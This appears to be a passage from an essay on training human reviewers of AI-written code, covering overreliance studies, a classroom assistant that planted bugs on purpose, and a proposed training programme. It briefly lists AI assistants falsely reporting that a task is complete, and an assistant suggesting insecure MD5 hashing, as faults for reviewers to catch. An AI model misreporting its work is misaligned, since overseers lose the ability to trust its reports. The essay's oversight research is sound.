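Another method is meant to keep the AI's answer from influencing a person too early. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They had 199 people decide, with advice from an AI, which ingredient to replace to cut a meal's carbohydrates. Some people had to make their own choice before they saw the advice, while others had to wait for it or click to request it. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation straight away. But people liked them less than designs that made overreliance easier.

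A programmer can do something similar before she opens a diff. For a bill of 100 dollars split among three people, she might write down shares of 33.34, 33.33 and 33.33. If the function then returns 33.33 three times, she will notice the missing cent. If she had seen the function's answer first, she might have found it reasonable. But the method works only if her own answer is right, and in one of Fakhoury and colleagues' tasks, half of the people gave a wrong answer. If the two answers differ, she should therefore check both before she rejects the code.

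### Practice with AI-written code

Researchers have begun to test exercises that use AI-generated code, mostly with students. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven exercises with simply showing learners the code and an explanation. In one exercise, learners put scrambled lines in order. In another, they followed the code line by line and predicted the values it would compute. In a third, called Lead-and-Reveal, they answered what each step should do before seeing the corresponding line.

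In the first experiment, 82 students used one of these methods on four tasks and then wrote code for two similar tasks without AI. Those who only saw the code and explanation averaged 31.5%, while those who used Lead-and-Reveal averaged 58.3%. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.058), but each group had only ten or eleven people, so a real benefit could have gone undetected.

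In a second experiment, 42 students used the plain display and revised versions of Lead-and-Reveal and the prediction exercise. Again, scores didn't differ significantly, but this time Lead-and-Reveal had the lowest average, at 55.0%, compared with 57.6% for the plain display and 64.3% for the prediction exercise. Lead-and-Reveal's earlier advantage may have been due to chance, though the researchers had also changed the exercise and the test.

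Lead-and-Reveal did seem to help people judge their own ability, but the difference was small. Their confidence had a correlation of 0.26 with their later scores, compared with 0.16 for the plain display. The *p*-value of 0.017 for the 0.26 correlation appears to have been calculated as if each student's two test tasks came from different people. With 42 independent results, it would not be statistically significant.

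The exercise most like code review gave the least encouraging results. The software put three or four errors into each piece of code, and learners had to find and fix them. They rated their frustration at 72.7 out of 100, compared with 46.7 for the plain display (*p* = 0.035, above the stricter 0.007 threshold the researchers set for comparing seven methods). Six of the eleven learners found the errors more confusing than instructive. Some also complained that the hints ended up giving away the answer and that the editor had no debugging tools. A version that fixed these problems might do better. Kazemitabaar and colleagues also tested whether people could write code afterwards, which is a different skill from reviewing it.

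In a much larger classroom study, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) analysed the work of 917 students in an introductory course at the University of Auckland, using an assistant that deliberately gave students faulty code. The students described five small programs to the assistant, which wrote them in C. Whenever its code passed a set of hidden tests, the system prompted the same model for five versions with a small bug, then showed the student the first one that ran but failed a test. If none did, the student got the correct code. One bug made a program return a list position that was one too high.

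Students could rarely finish a task just by asking the AI again, so they had to read and repair the code. About half of those who answered a questionnaire agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix, and many said in their comments that they had practised understanding and debugging code. The study had no control group and no before-and-after test, so it doesn't show whether they improved.

The exercise also omitted the hardest part of supervision, which is working out whether the code is faulty, because students saw which tests had failed. They also saw very little correct code, apart from the 7% of cases in which the system failed to produce a suitable bug, so they could have assumed that all the code was faulty and done almost as well.

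Instructors can also ask students to explain their code. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes an introductory course that permitted AI but required students to discuss their code in interviews. In a survey, 65% agreed that the interviews helped them avoid relying too much on AI, and 18% disagreed. Test scores did not change significantly. Because the course introduced several changes together, the interviews may have had no effect on scores or may have offset some harm from the AI.

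Experiments with working developers have tested warnings and instructions more often than practice. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) asked 76 freelance developers to store passwords. In three of the four conditions, an AI assistant suggested MD5, an old method that makes stolen passwords easy to crack. Security warnings, guidelines and reminders increased awareness, but 32% of the developers told that the AI's recommendations were insecure still accepted weak code, often with confidence.

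Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, found that explicit instructions to store passwords securely could move developers who used AI towards secure results. But someone has to think of the risk before giving such an instruction.

None of these studies trained people to review AI-written code and then measured both how many errors they caught and how many false alarms they raised on new code. Any training programme for reviewers therefore has to combine evidence from different studies.

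### A possible training programme

A reasonable programme would begin with many faults and full feedback and gradually become more like real work.

| Step | What the trainee does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Writes down the expected result and a likely fault before opening the diff | Inferred mainly from the experiment on meals; a small coding study supports thinking about tests first |
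| Check | Accepts or rejects the change, points to any fault and says how sure she is | Coding studies show the need for it, but have not tested it as training |
| Get feedback | Learns at once whether she was right, and why | Inferred from research on judgment; a coding classroom study supports explanations |
| Vary the faults | Meets several kinds of failure | Inferred from the spacecraft experiments |
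| Get feedback less often | Waits longer to learn the answers | Inferred from research on other skills |
| Meet fewer faults | Works towards the defect rate of real code | Inferred from research on image search |

For the bill-splitting function, the trainee might predict that the shares won't add up. She then tests it by splitting 100 dollars among three people, rejects the function and says she is 90% sure. She should rate her confidence every time because confidence is a poor guide to checking. O'Brien and colleagues found that less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves and experienced ones did the opposite, yet both groups reported similar checks. If she is right on only 60% of the verdicts she calls 90% sure, she learns to look again before relying on that feeling.

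Complete feedback covers the correct changes a reviewer rejected as well as the faults she missed. It should also explain how she could have found those faults. Students in Heickal and Lan's study did better with hints in plain language than with test cases. Professionals may need less explanation than beginners, but a failing test alone would still teach them little about what to look for in the next diff.

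The faults should include wrong calculations, missing requirements, unrequested changes, tests that repeat the code's mistake, and false reports that a task is complete. Otherwise trainees may learn to check for only one kind of failure, as the students in the spacecraft simulation apparently did.

Trainees get feedback after every change at first, then after every five, and finally at the end of a session, because research on physical skills suggests that people who get feedback on every attempt can come to depend on it. The programme should still give them all the answers eventually, or it will create the same hidden failures that make learning at work difficult.

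The share of faulty changes in the exercises should fall too. Suppose a trainee has learned to catch 80% of faults and wrongly rejects 20% of sound changes. If half of the changes in an exercise are faulty, four in five of her rejections are right. At work, where perhaps 5 in 100 changes are faulty, she would reject 4 faulty changes and 19 sound ones at the same rates. She needs practice at deciding when that much suspicion is worthwhile. She also needs to keep looking when faults are rare. Occasional short sessions with many faults might help with this, as they did in Wolfe's experiments.

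A full course might give a reviewer 20 changes with 10 faulty, then 40 with 10 faulty, then 60 with 3 faulty. At ten minutes each, those 120 changes take 20 hours. If 5% of payment code changes are faulty, each missed fault adds 40 hours of work, and the training raises her catch rate from 60% to 80%, it saves an average of 0.05 × 0.2 × 40 = 0.4 hours per change. She would recover the training time after reviewing 50 payment changes. For throwaway scripts, where a missed fault adds only half an hour, she would need to review 4,000.

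The 20-point improvement in that calculation is an assumption. A team could test it by comparing people who take the course with people who spend the same 20 hours reviewing the same changes without feedback. Several weeks later, both groups would review new changes, including some from an assistant they had not seen in training. The team would compare the groups' d′ to see whether the course had taught people to recognise faults, and their review times to check whether any improvement came only from taking longer.

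### Reasons to doubt the programme

Seeded defects may differ from the mistakes that assistants actually make. Pădurean and colleagues could compare the two directly, because their system planted bugs and their assistant also made natural ones. On the first faulty code in a session, students' next step succeeded 90% of the time if the bug was planted and 51% if it was natural. When they edited the code, they typically changed 4 characters to repair a planted bug and 24 to repair a natural one.

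The planted bugs were easier to repair, which isn't surprising because they started from correct code. Natural bugs more often came from a misunderstanding between the student and the assistant. In the bill-splitting app, a planted bug might round to one decimal place instead of two, whereas the original function had no rule for the leftover cent because nobody had asked for one. A reviewer could become very good at finding planted bugs and still overlook natural ones.

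A team can make its exercises more realistic by collecting faults that an assistant produced and that someone found only after the code had merged. This collection should include more misunderstandings and omissions than one made by asking a model to break correct code, though it won't include faults that nobody has found.

Training with failures could also make people distrust everything the AI writes. One of the Auckland students, after learning that the bugs were deliberate, suspected that other language models also give wrong answers to keep users sending prompts. According to Bahner and colleagues, an earlier study by Muir and Moray found that distrust of one part of a system spread to others. But in Bahner and colleagues' own experiment, students who had experienced missed alarms didn't check the aid's diagnoses any more than the other group did. Li and Steyvers's participants also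 became warier of an overconfident AI without rejecting most of its right answers.

Training may therefore lead people to distrust all AI-generated code, but it doesn't have to. Such distrust would show up as a higher false-alarm rate, meaning that trainees reject sound code more often. Trainees should see plenty of sound code and get feedback whenever they reject it. An exercise in which nearly everything is faulty, like the one in Auckland, gives them no reason to learn when to accept code.

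A third problem is that training may go out of date. If a new model handles rounding well but starts to leave out permission checks, a reviewer who has learned to look for rounding errors will spend her time on the wrong thing. Working out the expected result from the requirement should remain useful for longer, because it doesn't depend on knowing which mistakes a model tends to make. Studies have found that error management training helps a lot on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that it may also last, though they did not test people on a new generation of AI. Teams would need to replace some of the test changes after each major update, which makes the programme more expensive, but they would have to do this anyway once reviewers began to recognise the old ones.

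Money for training reviewers might be better spent on automated checks. Trained reviewers can get bored or leave the company, while an automated test keeps running on every change. In Anthropic's test, the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

Whether training reviewers works better than adding an automated check depends on which faults each one catches. Suppose 100 faulty changes reach a team in a year and its reviewers catch 60, so 40 get through. Training that raises the catch rate to 80% would cut that to 20. An automated check that removes half of the faults at random before review would also leave 20, since the reviewers would miss 40% of the remaining 50. But if the check finds only faults the reviewers would have caught anyway, 40 would still get through, and the check would only save the reviewers some work.

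An automated check is probably better for faults that someone can describe in advance, such as a password written into the code. People are more useful when the fault depends on what the code is for, as with the odd cent left over when a total is split into shares. But once the team has decided that the shares must add up to the total, it can put that rule in an automated test so that reviewers don't have to remember it.

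A team can measure how much the two approaches overlap by running the same 40 changes through its automated checks and recording which of the ten seeded defects they catch and which sound changes they wrongly flag. If the checks catch seven defects and the reviewers catch six of the same seven, more practice on those kinds of defect would help little. The three defects that the checks missed would be better training material.
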